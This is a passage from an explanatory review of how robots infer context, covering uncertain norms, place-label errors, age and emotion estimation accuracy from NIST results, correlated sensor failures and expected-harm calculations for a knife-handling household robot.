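The checker considered every combination of contexts, including those a faulty sensor might produce, and every order in which they could change. An agent that believes there is a fire will therefore try to evacuate despite any mistake about another context, such as wrongly believing that it is daytime or that a parent is wrapping presents.

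The theorem does not cover undetected fires or establish that the evacuation will succeed, and "eventually" has no time limit. If burnt toast sets off the detector, the system still meets the specification by sending everyone outside. To prove that the agent responds to every real fire, an engineer would also have to assume that every real fire makes the agent believe there is one. Only tests of the smoke detectors could support that assumption, and no detector is perfect.

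Formal verification can also return a counterexample when a property does not hold. Dennis and colleagues suggest this would help users who change their household's rules, because it could show them a situation where the new rules conflict with a safety requirement. Verification could find a fault in the rules but not in a sensor such as a smoke detector.

### Norms with uncertainty intervals

In this research, a *norm* is a rule that an action or state is obligatory, permitted or forbidden in a given context. Both the rule and the context may be uncertain. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) proposed attaching a Dempster–Shafer interval to each of a robot's rules so that the robot could calculate how strongly a conclusion follows.

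In one example, somebody in a kitchen asks the robot for something to cut a tomato. Under one rule, an object with a sharp edge can be used for cutting in a kitchen, and the robot gives this rule a confidence of 0.8. From its vision system, the robot has a confidence of 0.95 that the knife has a sharp edge. Its confidence that the setting is a kitchen is 1.0. The robot multiplies the three numbers, 0.95 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.76, and concludes that the knife is suitable with an interval of [0.76, 1], where 0.76 is the belief and 1 is the plausibility.

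Unlike a behaviour tree's condition, this calculation can account for uncertainty about the context. If the robot's confidence that it was in a kitchen were 0.5, the interval's lower bound would fall from 0.76 to 0.38. But the example sets that confidence at 1.0. A robot that was wrongly certain it was in a kitchen would get the same interval, so the error would be undetectable from the interval alone.

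Sarathy and colleagues add a moral check before each action. The robot compares its planned action with scenes in its memory and checks whether the most similar one was acceptable. When it plans to bring the knife to a person without warning, the closest match is an attack with a baseball bat, which has a similarity score of 0.4465. A surprise gift of flowers scores 0.4285, and a person who calls out a warning while carrying a hot saucepan scores 0.2910. Since the bat scene is unacceptable, the robot changes its plan and speaks before it approaches. The saucepan scene then becomes the closest match, and the robot goes ahead.

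Only the top match determines whether the plan is acceptable, and the scene with the bat ranks ahead of the scene with the flowers by just 0.018. One difference between them is that a bat can serve as a weapon. If the robot failed to register that a knife can too, the flowers scene might rank first, and the robot would walk up silently with the knife. This position paper gives one worked example and reports no trial with a wrong context.

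Ayub and Wagner used the same type of norm on Pepper, the robot that learned to recognise rooms on a university campus. At each location, Pepper could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about whether actions such as talking loudly, walking or filming were allowed. A single answer was enough to make it certain that filming was forbidden in a bathroom, [0,0], or permitted in a kitchen, [1,1]. When the experimenter rejected quiet talking in one library and allowed it in another, the interval became [0,0.5].

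The experimenter typed in the correct name of each place before Pepper asked its questions. This kept Pepper's norms in the right categories even though it had misidentified two of the ten locations. Without that correction, it might have mistaken a bathroom for a kitchen, looked up the kitchen's rule for filming and found [1,1], meaning that filming was certainly allowed. It would then have filmed in the bathroom. The interval reflects disagreement about what the rule is, so it does not account for the chance that the robot has misidentified the room.

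*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) builds similar norms from sentences people say, and combines the evidence for each norm with Dempster's rule. Its example is a norm about eating on a bus. More teachers can make the robot more confident about that norm, but they do not help it determine whether it is on a bus.

### Refusing to take a picture in the washroom

Pepper never acted on the norms it learned. Jackson, Li and colleagues went further by connecting place recognition to a planner that rejects plans that would break a norm (*An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, 2021).

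A wheeled robot operated in a university building with a corridor, a laboratory, a study room and a washroom. A laser scanner produced a three-dimensional image of the surroundings, and software matched it to one of the four places. Laser scanning works in poor light and in all directions, which removes some of the usual causes of error. The software then passed a single label, such as "corridor", to the planner as an initial fact.

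In each place, a person told the robot to report who was there. To do this, the robot had to make a noise to get people's attention and then take a picture. The planner had a norm against taking pictures in the washroom, which it converted into a constraint that every step of a plan had to satisfy. In the other three places, it returned the three-step plan. In the washroom, it found no acceptable plan and identified the conflict between taking a picture and being in a washroom as the reason.

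One impressive aspect of this result is that the planner looked ahead to what the command would require. The command did not mention a picture, and a robot that checked only the command's wording or first step would not have detected a problem.

But the planner could not check the label. If the robot mistook the washroom for the corridor, the constraint would not apply, and the planner would return a plan that included the picture. If it mistook the corridor for the washroom, it would refuse a harmless request. The second mistake would be easier to notice because Jackson and colleagues planned to have the robot explain its refusals. A person in the corridor who was told that pictures were forbidden in washrooms would know immediately that the robot had mistaken its location. After the first mistake, there would be no refusal to explain, and the people in the washroom would hear a noise before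 the robot took their picture.

Jackson and colleagues report no trial with a wrong place label. They used recorded laser scans, partly to avoid gathering students during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the robot did not carry out the plans. The trial showed that the components worked together when the label was right.

### Learning the rules from people

Designers can also ask people what a robot should do in each context. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes how the Open Roboethics initiative did this for a mail-delivery robot that needs to use a lift and meets a person there. Eight people ranked four behaviours in twelve scenarios. The scenarios varied by whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was already in the lift or waiting for it, and whether the person was in a wheelchair, carrying heavy items or empty-handed. The robot could give way, do nothing, ask the person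 to leave the lift, or explain that its mail was urgent and ask whether the person was in a hurry.

For urgent mail, respondents ranked conversation as the best behaviour, whoever the person was and wherever they stood. For other mail, they always wanted the robot to give way. The researchers then trained a PR2, a large wheeled robot with two arms, to choose the favoured behaviour. A learning program tried different responses and received its largest reward for the one respondents liked best and its largest penalty for the one they liked least.

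The robot has to match its situation to one of twelve scenarios, but only the urgency of the mail changes what it should do. If it mistakes a person in a wheelchair for someone carrying boxes, it still behaves correctly. It can learn how urgent its delivery is from its instructions, without judging anything about a stranger. The survey produced a policy that tolerates most perception errors, apparently unintentionally. The robot can also learn from the conversation whether someone is in a hurry, which its sensors would struggle to detect.

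A larger group of respondents might well have made an exception for wheelchair users. The PR2 also chose whichever of the twelve scenarios fit most closely, so it would have to treat even a lost child or a group of six people as one of them. The article reports no test in which the robot identified the wrong scenario.

### Robots that negotiate

*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) lets individual users set the priorities. In its airport example, two robots pushing passengers in wheelchairs reach a lift with room for only one of them. One passenger, Alice, has an injured leg, and the other, Bob, is elderly and his flight is about to leave. Each passenger has used an app to grade how strongly they favour giving way to different kinds of people, and the grades can differ between places such as an airport and a hospital.

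At the airport, Alice gives a grade of 2 to elderly people, 3 to injured people and 5 to people in an emergency. Bob's robot first reveals that he is elderly. This gives him a score of 2, less than the 3 for Alice's own injury, so her robot refuses to give way. Bob's robot then adds that his flight is boarding, which counts as an emergency and raises his score to 2 + 5 = 7, so Alice's robot gives way. Revealing one condition at a time limits how much private information the robots exchange.

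A mistake about the place would not change the outcome in this case. If Alice's robot used her hospital grades, her injury would score 4 instead of 3, and she would still give way to Bob. But if Bob's robot had an outdated departure time for his flight, it could count only his age, and his score would remain at 2. When negotiation fails, the robots use a fixed rule such as first come, first served, so Bob might miss his flight.

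Passengers select their own conditions in the app, and the robots get flight details from boarding cards. The robots therefore don't have to guess from a camera image whether someone is injured, but their decisions may rest on false or outdated entries. Memon and colleagues tested the design on real robots, which reached an agreement in more than 73% of scenarios and took 0.67 seconds on average. The 73% would include any agreements based on false conditions.

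*SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) presents an architecture meant to let a robot recognise social norms, act on them and learn them over time as it interacts with people. Any robot that learns as it acts might do the wrong thing when it misreads the context, and might also store what it learns under the wrong context and repeat the mistake later.

In a newer system, a single robot negotiates with itself. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is guiding one person when another asks for help. The robot builds a case for each person in turn, using that person's conditions and the other person's grades. Users declare some conditions, and the robot infers others from data or sensors.

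The researchers invented ten users and simulated all 45 possible pairs twice, so that each person took a turn as the one who interrupts. In all 90 cases, the robot reached the outcome the researchers had worked out by hand, and the outcome for each pair was the same regardless of who had been there first. But the researchers gave the robot the users' conditions directly, so the results confirm that the software follows the negotiation rules but don't show how it would handle a false condition.

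In the paper's example, Bob is elderly, and Alice urgently needs a bathroom and has a small child with her. Bob's grades are 5 for people with a small child, 4 for elderly people and 3 for urgency. Suppose the robot is guiding Bob when Alice interrupts. Her child scores 5 against 4 for Bob's age, so the robot switches to Alice. If the robot fails to notice the child, Alice scores only 3 for urgency, and the negotiation ends without agreement. Under a first-come-first-served rule, the robot then stays with Bob.

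If Alice had been there first, the same error would not have hurt her. Her own grades are 2 for elderly people and 3 for urgency, so she would not give way to Bob, and she would keep the robot under the first-come rule. When the child is missing from the data, the outcome therefore depends on who arrived first, which it never did in the 90 tests. Reichert and colleagues leave reasoning about uncertain user information to future work.

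## How contextual sensors go wrong

A robot might miss the small child at Alice's side because one camera frame was blurred, its camera sits too high to see anyone under a metre tall, its picture is a minute old, or its software was trained mostly on photographs of adults. It might also record a child who isn't there if someone who knows its rules pretends to have one with them to get help sooner. All of these errors leave a wrong entry in the robot's memory, but they need different remedies. The usual remedy, taking more readings and averaging them, works well only against the blurred frame.

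### Noise and bias

*Random noise* scatters sensor readings on both sides of a value, while *bias* shifts them all in the same direction. Age-estimation software has both kinds of error.

The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself nearly every day since 2000. For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran 1,991 of these self-portraits through age-estimation programs. Kalina was usually only a day older in each photo, but the programs' estimates changed by an average of one to three years from one photo to the next. He kept the same pose and, for several years, the same model of camera, so the likely causes were clothes, hair, room lighting and electronic noise.

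Averaging reduces this scatter by the square root of the number of readings if the errors are independent, so 2.4 years in single photos becomes 0.4 years in an average of 36. A robot's video camera can collect 36 frames in a second or two, but their errors are far from independent. In a 60-second phone video of a NIST researcher, the estimates varied even when the researcher kept still, and more when the researcher talked, smiled or frowned. Smoothing is still worthwhile because a label that keeps changing can be dangerous, as it was when an Uber test car repeatedly reclassified a pedestrian before hitting her in 2018.

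Thick-rimmed glasses tended to raise the estimates in the first half of the same video. More frames from that half would not have helped, because the researcher wore the glasses in all of them.

Kalina's photos show a larger bias. The six programs in the original 2024 edition overestimated his age in nearly every photo, typically by about five years. Nobody has established why, though he may look old for his age. Among the 33 programs tested since, the one whose estimates changed least from photo to photo was the least accurate, with an average error of 10.8 years. A family that judged a robot by how consistent its answers were might well have picked that program. Averaging the estimates would have increased the robot's confidence without correcting the error.

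The same problem can occur when care robots try to detect emotion. Parkinson's disease often stiffens the facial muscles, so a robot may read a man with the disease as calm every morning, even when he is in pain.

Correcting a bias requires some outside information about the right answer. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) reports tests in which programs also received an earlier photo of the same person and their age in it. The mean error fell from 3.02 years to 1.99 for Idemia's program and from 5.49 to 3.63 for Neurotechnology's, so a good part of the error remained. A household robot could easily store such photos of the family, but it would have none of a visitor.

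### Missing, old and unfamiliar inputs

Sometimes a sensor gives no reading. Hanaoka and colleagues counted how often each age-estimation program failed to return an age. For people aged 18 to 24, a program from Jumio failed on 4.3% of photos from border crossings but only 0.1% of police mugshots. Border officers use webcams, and travellers often have their heads turned or their faces badly lit, so the border photos are closer to what a robot sees in a kitchen. Most of the other programs returned an age for almost every photo, but a program that always returns an age will do so even when the photo is too poor to support an estimate.

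Missing readings are more of a problem because they do not occur at random. A camera at the height of an adult's chest will miss toddlers more often than their parents. If the robot skips every frame without a face and averages the rest, it will underestimate the number of children in the house, and collecting more frames from the same height will not correct the error.

A correct reading can also go out of date before the robot uses it. Suppose a care robot records at lunchtime that an elderly man's daughter is visiting. She leaves at two through a door the robot can't see. At four he asks the robot to fetch the stepladder, and it still treats her as present and able to steady him. Averaging readings over time makes this error worse because the old readings outnumber the new ones. A better remedy is to set how long each fact stays valid. "An adult is present" might stay valid for a minute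 or two, while a date of birth never expires.

Processing also takes time. According to *Beyond accuracy*, an analysis of NIST's results by the trade publication Biometric Update, the age estimators it compared took between 0.29 and 1.4 seconds per estimate. A running child can cross a small kitchen in 1.4 seconds, so the robot has to make sure it assigns each age estimate to the right person.

Software can fail on a kind of input that its training did not cover. This may have happened in NIST's tests of inbut-000, a program that estimates age from photos. For people aged 18 to 24, its mean error was 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photos. NIST's *daon_001*, a results page for a different program, states that US consulates in Mexico collected the visa photos, which are small and in some cases are photographs of printed photographs. The image format, the population or something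 else may have caused the larger error. An error caused by a feature that all the photos share affects every estimate, so averaging the estimates cannot remove it.

A care robot will meet people who are wearing oxygen masks, lying on their sides or bandaged across the face. If its developers trained it on upright, uncovered faces, it may still estimate an age for each of these people without indicating that the estimate could be wrong. It needs a separate test for unfamiliar input, like the distance threshold that Pepper used for unknown rooms.

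### How well software judges age

Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* analyses NIST's newest results, dated 6 November 2026. On about 6.2 million visa photos of people aged 0 to 90, the best program, from ROC, was off by 2.3 years on average and within three years of the true age 71% of the time. The best program in 2014 was off by 4.3 years on average on the same collection. The lowest mean error is now 0.91 years for children aged 12 and under and 1.45 years for teenagers aged 13 to 17.

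With errors this small, good software should almost never mistake a six-year-old for an adult, but it has far more difficulty near a legal or household age limit. If the rule for the knife is "eighteen or over", an error of one year is enough for a seventeen-year-old to pass. Overestimating age is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it for a robot with a knife. Biometric Update's earlier analysis found that programs tend to overestimate young people's ages, and that two of the most accurate programs markedly overestimated teenagers' ages.

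British shops that sell alcohol deal with similar uncertainty by asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification, although the legal age is 18. NIST tests age-estimation software under the same policy. In its August 2025 report, Regula's program judged 0.1% of fourteen-year-olds, 2.4% of seventeen-year-olds and 12% of twenty-year-olds to be 25 or older. The weakest program judged 52% of the seventeen-year-olds to be 25 or older. Raising the threshold to 28 cut Regula's figure for seventeen-year-olds to 0.5%.

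A higher threshold also sends more adults for a further check. With every age from 18 to 71 counted equally, Regula's program sent 12.6% of adults for a further check at a threshold of 25 and 19.0% at 28. Few of them were older people who looked young. The seven ages from 18 to 24 make up 13% of that range, so even a perfect age estimator would have sent about as many people for a check at a threshold of 25. Nearly all of the inconvenience would fall on the young adults in the household.

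Real error rates therefore depend heavily on the person's age, unlike those of the face classifier in the knife example. Bayes' rule needs a different error rate for a family with a six-year-old than for one with a seventeen-year-old, even if both buy the same robot.

Image quality also affects accuracy. On photos of people aged 18 to 24, Yoti's age-estimation program had a mean error of 2.4 years for mugshots and 4.3 years for border photos. The border photos average 38 pixels between the eyes, according to NIST, whereas Yoti reports about 150 in its own live checks. A robot across the room from someone will also capture few pixels of their face, so it should probably move closer before relying on an estimate.

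Programs can still do well on border photos. In the November 2026 results, the best one estimated that only 0.2% of males and 0.3% of females under 18 were 25 or older. According to Biometric Update, only one of 61 programs, from Idemia, kept such errors below 1% for both sexes, at British and American drinking ages, on every type of photo that NIST used.

An accurate program can become less accurate for some people when its developer releases a new version. One company, Shufti, submitted an update that reduced its mean error for people aged 65 and over from 10.3 years to 5.9, but raised its error for children from 2.9 years to 11.9. A robot that could tell children from their parents before such an update might be unable to do so afterward, even if the release notes accurately described the new version as better for older users.

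### Unequal errors

NIST compares results by sex and by region of birth, which it uses as a rough proxy for ethnicity. In Hanaoka's figures for people aged 14 to 30, the mean error ranged from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. Errors were larger for women than for men.

The gaps can be wider near a threshold. Regula's program, one of the best in the August 2025 edition, estimated about 7% of seventeen-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or older. The figure was 2% for girls born in Eastern Europe, 0.3% for boys born in East Africa and zero for boys born in Eastern Europe. The 7% figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some programs make this error more often for boys than for girls.

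Overestimating a group's age lets more of its teenagers through, but it also makes its young adults less likely to face an unnecessary check. Biometric Update calculated that, at a threshold of 25, programs accepted on average 70% of 24-year-old men born in East Africa and 51% of 24-year-old women born in Eastern Europe, so the women have to prove their age more often.

Developers can reduce these differences, though not always for every group. Neurotechnology's first program estimated that 76% of seventeen-year-old boys born in East Africa and 84% of those born in West Africa were 25 or older. Its second program reduced those rates to 12% and 10%, but the rate for boys born in East Asia went from 36% to 37%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that the disparities were shrinking among new submissions. By November,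 the program with the most even results still had an average gap of 2.0 years between the groups whose ages it overestimated and underestimated most.

Average accuracy across all groups is a poor guide to how well age-estimation software will work in one household, because a home robot sees the same few faces every day rather than the thousands a shop camera sees. If the software overestimates the age of East African girls, and the family has a fifteen-year-old daughter from Kenya, the robot will overestimate her age every time she asks for something.

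### What a face reveals about emotion

NIST can check an age estimate against a date of birth, but no comparable record exists for anger. Developers usually test an emotion classifier by comparing its output with labels that people have given to pictures of faces. A high score means the output matches those labels, but the person in the picture may have felt something else or may have been an actor.

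*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether facial movements reveal what someone feels. It concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But the expression of each emotion varies considerably between cultures, situations and people in the same situation, and one facial movement can go with several emotions. Barrett told reporters that people scowl less than 30% of the time when angry.

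That figure limits even a camera that detects every scowl. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people who ask the fetch robot for a knife are angry, 30% of those 50 scowl, and 4% of the other 950 also scowl because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. Only 15 of the 53 scowls, or 28%, come from angry people, and the robot misses the other 35 angry people. Watching for longer does little to help the robot detect anger in people who don't scowl when angry.

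Other researchers thought this picture too pessimistic. In *Mapping the Passions*, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) argued that the usual list of six basic emotions, each with one standard face, was too narrow a test because people express many more states and use the voice and body as well as the face. *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network to examine six million videos from 144 countries. It found that the links between expressions and contexts, such as weddings or sports, were about 70% the same across twelve regions of the world.

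This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary, but it supports the fetch robot's use of them less than it may seem to. The network learned to label expressions from English-speaking raters in India, so the study measured what those raters would have called each expression. The study also found its pattern across millions of videos, where even a weak tendency can show up clearly, while the robot has to judge one person in a kitchen.

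Both sides agree that the surroundings help people interpret a face. This creates a circular problem for the fetch robot, which uses a person's emotion to decide how to handle a request but may need to understand the situation to recognise the emotion. For example, tears may come from chopping onions or from distress after a phone call.

The European Union's AI Act cites limited reliability as one reason for concern about emotion recognition systems. Since February 2025, it has banned them in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban does not cover private homes.

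### When two sensors make the same mistake

With independent errors, two "adult" results left a 0.7% chance that the person asking for the knife was a child. If the voice classifier always repeats the face classifier's result, that chance rises to 2.7%. Of 1,000 requests, 200 come from children, and both classifiers label the same 20 children as adults. They also correctly label the same 720 adults. The robot therefore gets two "adult" results in 740 requests, and the chance of a child is 20/740, about four times what the robot calculates by assuming independent errors.

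Two "child" verdicts become less informative too. Both classifiers now label 180 children and 80 adults as children, so the probability that the person is a child is 69% instead of 90%. Because the two classifiers never disagree, the robot also loses a warning that independent classifiers would have given in 260 of the 1,000 requests.

A developer with many hours of video but few records of the speakers' ages might use a face classifier to label the speakers by age, then train a voice classifier on those labels. The voice classifier would learn many of the face classifier's mistakes along with its correct answers.

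More often, the two sensors share only some of their errors. When one cause makes several sensors wrong together, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. For example, puberty deepens a boy's voice at about the time it makes his face look older, so a kitchen robot's face and voice classifiers may both mistake him for an adult. A common-cause failure can also occur when a mother talks on the phone beside the robot while her child asks for the knife. The camera may capture her face and the microphone her voice, so both classifiers will correctly report an adult, even though the child is the one asking.

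Suppose the voice classifier is wrong about 10 of the 20 children whom the face classifier mistakes for adults, instead of the 4 expected if the two classifiers' errors were independent. It is still wrong about 40 of the 200 children, so its accuracy for children remains 80%. If nothing changes for the adults, a person whom both classifiers label an adult now has a 1.7% chance of being a child. Testing each classifier separately would not reveal the problem, so the developer has to test both on the same people and count how often both are wrong. A small trial may not be enough, because among 40 children the expected number of shared errors would be 2, compared with 0.8 if the errors were independent.

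Reliability engineers often use a simple model for such cases, in which a fraction β (beta) of each sensor's errors has a cause that affects all the sensors. If each of *n* sensors is wrong with probability *q*, the chance that all of them are wrong is approximately

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

If *q* = 0.1 and β = 0.1, two sensors are both wrong about 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. With a third sensor, all three are wrong 1.07% of the time, compared with 0.1% under independence. The chance that all the sensors are wrong stays above 1% however many more of the same kind the designer adds, because the shared causes still affect all of them. At that point, reducing β helps much more than adding a fourth microphone.

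Sensors that fail for different reasons are less likely to all be wrong at once. A depth camera with its own infrared light can measure someone's height in the dark, when an ordinary camera sees very little. A smart lock may show whether any adult is at home. A list of the family's birthdays gives a child's age even when puberty has changed how the child looks, but the robot has to recognise the child before it can look up the date, and if it recognises people by face, it still depends on the ordinary camera.

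Using different kinds of sensors has limits. Height, voice and face all measure physical maturity, so an unusually tall sixteen-year-old may pass all three tests. Different sensors may also depend on the same clock, the same battery or the same program for deciding who is speaking. An added sensor may also be less accurate and can make the more dangerous error more common, as the voice classifier did in the knife example.

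### Tests with damaged sensors

Researchers have tested this kind of failure more systematically in driverless cars than in household robots. Many of these cars combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. *MSC-Bench* (2025) applied 16 types of corruption, including bad weather and sensor failures, to six systems that detect objects and four that build road maps. Both kinds of system were highly susceptible, especially when a disruption affected the cameras and LiDAR at once. The beta model would predict this, since a second sensor gives little protection against a disruption that also disables it.

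Using a damaged sensor can be worse than leaving it out. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes this problem in systems that label the objects and surfaces in a scene. Sensor failures and calibration drift, the gradual misalignment of sensors, reduced the scores of leading systems by 5 to 16 percentage points. The paper proposes a system that estimates how reliable the camera is at each moment and gives its data less weight when the estimate is low. Under sensor failure, this system lost 1.2 points, while a strong competitor lost about 5.

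In the knife example, suppose a loud extractor fan makes the voice classifier no better than guessing. The face classifier reports "child" and the voice classifier reports "adult". A robot that still gives the voice report its usual weight puts the chance of a child at 36%, when it should ignore that report and use the face alone, which gives 69%. The extra sensor has changed the robot's best guess from "child" to "adult". The robot could prevent this by lowering the sensor's weight in proportion to the noise, provided it can tell how noisy the kitchen is.

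Other designs focus on missing inputs. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) presents a detector that can work with the camera, the LiDAR or both, and reports improved robustness on MultiCorrupt, a benchmark with ten types of degradation. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) describes another method, ModalPatch, which predicts a temporarily missing input from earlier ones. That may work well for a car over a fraction of a second. In the care home, a robot that predicted the daughter's presence from the lunchtime readings would be relying on outdated information.

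*Repair Before You Fuse* also warns that published scores from different papers are hard to compare because the benchmarks simulate different types and severities of damage. The scores are even harder to apply to a robot in a kitchen, because no instrument can confirm that somebody is angry the way a laser can confirm that a pedestrian is ten metres away.

### People who deceive the sensors

The error rates cited so far come from people who were not trying to mislead the software. Hanaoka and colleagues did not measure the effects of disguises, cosmetics or other attempts at deception, and they left out live sessions in which a person can present their face to the camera several times.

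The second omission matters for a robot that lives with teenagers, who can ask again. If a seventeen-year-old has a 2.4% chance of passing as 25 on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in ten is about 22%. The real figure probably differs for any given teenager, because part of the error is a bias that stays the same each time. Still, the random part of the error gives anyone who keeps trying a better chance of passing. The fetch robot's cool-down periods give some protection, although its designers may not have intended this. Combining the estimates from all the attempts, instead of judging each request separately, would give more protection.

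Averaging is less useful when a person can keep up a deception for as long as the robot watches. A second sensor helps if the deception fools only one of the two, but a deception that fools both is a common cause of error. Suppose that a deception fools both the face and the voice classifier in 10 of the 200 children's requests, and that the classifiers err independently on the other 190, as before. After two "adult" verdicts, the chance that the person is a child is then 2.3%, more than three times the original figure. Tests on cooperative volunteers would not have revealed this increase.

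The standard defence is *presentation attack detection*, software that checks whether the face in front of the camera is real and undisguised. Hanaoka notes that age-estimation systems usually require it in practice. NIST evaluated such software separately in September 2023 and found that some programs detected certain types of attack well, but none detected every type. Combining programs could work better than using one, presumably because they missed different attacks.

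Unlike a shop, a household knows most of the people who will try to fool its robot about their age. If the robot recognises the family's sixteen-year-old and has her birthday on file, she can't get wine by looking older. She would have to pass as a different person, which an identity check can make harder than passing as someone older. With a visiting friend, the robot would have only its age estimate to rely on.

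## How a wrong inference turns into harm

A robot might serve wine to a sixteen-year-old it mistakes for her older sister, or hand a knife to a six-year-old it mistakes for an adult. Each is one misclassification, so a score that only counts errors weights them equally, even though the second is probably more dangerous. To compare sensors or policies by their consequences, a designer has to combine how often each error happens with how much harm it does.

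### Expected harm

Harm depends on the action the robot takes and on the true context. A *harm table* gives a value for each combination. For the knife request, suppose giving a child the knife has a harm of 100, refusing an adult has a harm of 1, and the two correct actions have a harm of 0.

| Action | A child is asking | An adult is asking |
|---|---|---|
| hand over the knife | 100 | 0 |
| refuse | 0 | 1 |

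*Expected harm* is the average harm per request over many requests. For every pair of a true context *c* and an inferred context *i*, the designer multiplies the probability of *c*, the probability that the robot infers *i* when *c* is true, and the harm of the resulting action in *c*. Adding up these products gives

*H* = Σ *P*(*c*) × *P*(*i* | *c*) × *h*(*a*(*i*), *c*)

where *a*(*i*) is the action that the policy assigns to the inferred context and *h* is the value in the harm table.

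If the robot with the face and voice classifiers acts on the most probable context, it refuses only when both classifiers report a child. In 1,000 requests, it gives the knife to 56 of the 200 children (28%) and refuses 16 of the 800 adults (2%).

| True context | Inferred context | *P*(*c*) | *P*(*i* given *c*) | Harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| child | adult | 0.2 | 0.28 | 100 | 5.600 |
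| child | child | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| adult | child | 0.8 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.016 |
| adult | adult | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

The expected harm is 5.62 per request. A child gets the knife in 5.6% of all requests, and this error accounts for nearly all of the total.

If the manufacturer raises the accuracy of the face classifier from 90% to 95%, the robot gives the knife to 10 children instead of 56 and refuses 40 adults instead of 16. Expected harm falls to 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 1 = 1.04, less than a fifth of its previous value, although the robot's overall accuracy rises only from 92.8% to 95.0%.

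Most of this improvement comes from a change in what the robot does when the face suggests a child and the voice an adult. With 95% accuracy, the better camera software raises the probability of a child in this case from 36% to 54%, so the robot now refuses to hand over the knife, and expected harm falls to 1.04. If the robot still handed it over, the better software would reduce expected harm only to 4.81.

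The values 100 and 1 are judgements. The 100 is an average over what might happen next, since most children who get hold of a bread knife will not cut themselves. The exact values hardly affect the comparison between these two robots, because the one with the better face classifier does less harm as long as giving a child a knife is at least about half as bad as refusing an adult. They matter more in other comparisons. A robot that refused everybody would score 0.8, lower than either of these robots, but that result depends a good deal on whether 1 is the right value for a refusal.

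Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, use a similar calculation to plan the movements of household robots. They define the impact of a failure as the probability of a harmful interaction multiplied by its severity. A robot carrying a bottle of hot water past someone in a hallway should therefore hold it on the side away from the person, in case it drops the bottle. Their formula leaves out the probability of the failure itself, because they are concerned with breakdowns that nobody can predict or prevent. That probability should be included when the failure is a misread context, because a designer can measure how often a robot mistakes children for adults, and can buy a better sensor.

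### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

The voice classifier makes the original robot more accurate overall, but it also leads the robot to give knives to more children. With the face classifier alone, expected harm would be 2.08 instead of 5.62. A buyer who compared the two robots by accuracy would choose the original, which gives knives to nearly three times as many children.

The same problem affects software that judges actions directly. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) proposes a program that checks a robot arm's tasks before the arm carries them out. A language model reads a description of each task and estimates the probability that the task is unethical. The program combines this probability with two measures of the model's uncertainty into a risk score. If the score reaches a threshold, the arm moves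 to a safe pose instead of doing the task.

In the test, the model correctly classified 1,173 acceptable descriptions and 866 ethically sensitive ones. It also flagged 324 acceptable descriptions as sensitive (false positives) and passed 419 sensitive ones as acceptable (false negatives). Its accuracy was about 73%, but it missed about a third of the sensitive cases.

The accuracy would have been the same whether all 743 errors were false positives or all were false negatives, but the harm would differ. With the harm values from the knife example, the average harm per description would be 0.27 if all the errors were false positives and 26.7, a hundred times as much, if all were false negatives. The actual mixture gives 15.2.

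These harm values are borrowed, and 15.2 is not an estimate for any real arm. The counts come from written descriptions in ETHICS, a collection of everyday moral judgements, so they involve no sensor readings or robot actions. The paper gives no value for the threshold, which would determine how many of the 419 missed cases the arm carried out. The model also overfitted, or learned its training examples too closely. Its loss, a measure of error, rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on examples held back from training. The paper calls this consistent with a conservative safety filter, which is hard to accept because such a filter should make more false-positive errors than false-negative ones, and this model made fewer.

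### Errors that change nothing

In 280 of the 1,000 knife requests, at least one of the original robot's two classifiers is wrong. The robot takes the wrong action in only 72 of them. In the other 208, it does what it would have done with perfect readings, so the errors are harmless.

All 208 of these harmless cases involve adults. If either classifier makes a mistake about a child, the child gets the knife. The policy therefore protects adults from a single sensor error but not children. This is the wrong way round, because the harm is 1 for an adult and 100 for a child.

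When a robot makes a series of decisions, whether an error matters can also depend on when it happens. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) analyses a model of a car approaching a stretch of pavement that holds a pedestrian, an object or nothing. The car must stop there for a pedestrian and must not stop otherwise. The analysis starts with a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each kind of thing. This table supplies the *P*(*i* | *c*) in the formula for expected harm, but the paper uses it to calculate the probability that the car obeys its rules.

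In one confusion matrix, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times out of 15, as an object 2 times, and as nothing 3 times. The car can change its speed by only one unit per step. It slows down for both pedestrians and objects, but speeds up if it detects nothing. Mistaking the pedestrian for an object is therefore harmless until the last step, when the label has to be "pedestrian" because the car slows for an object without stopping.

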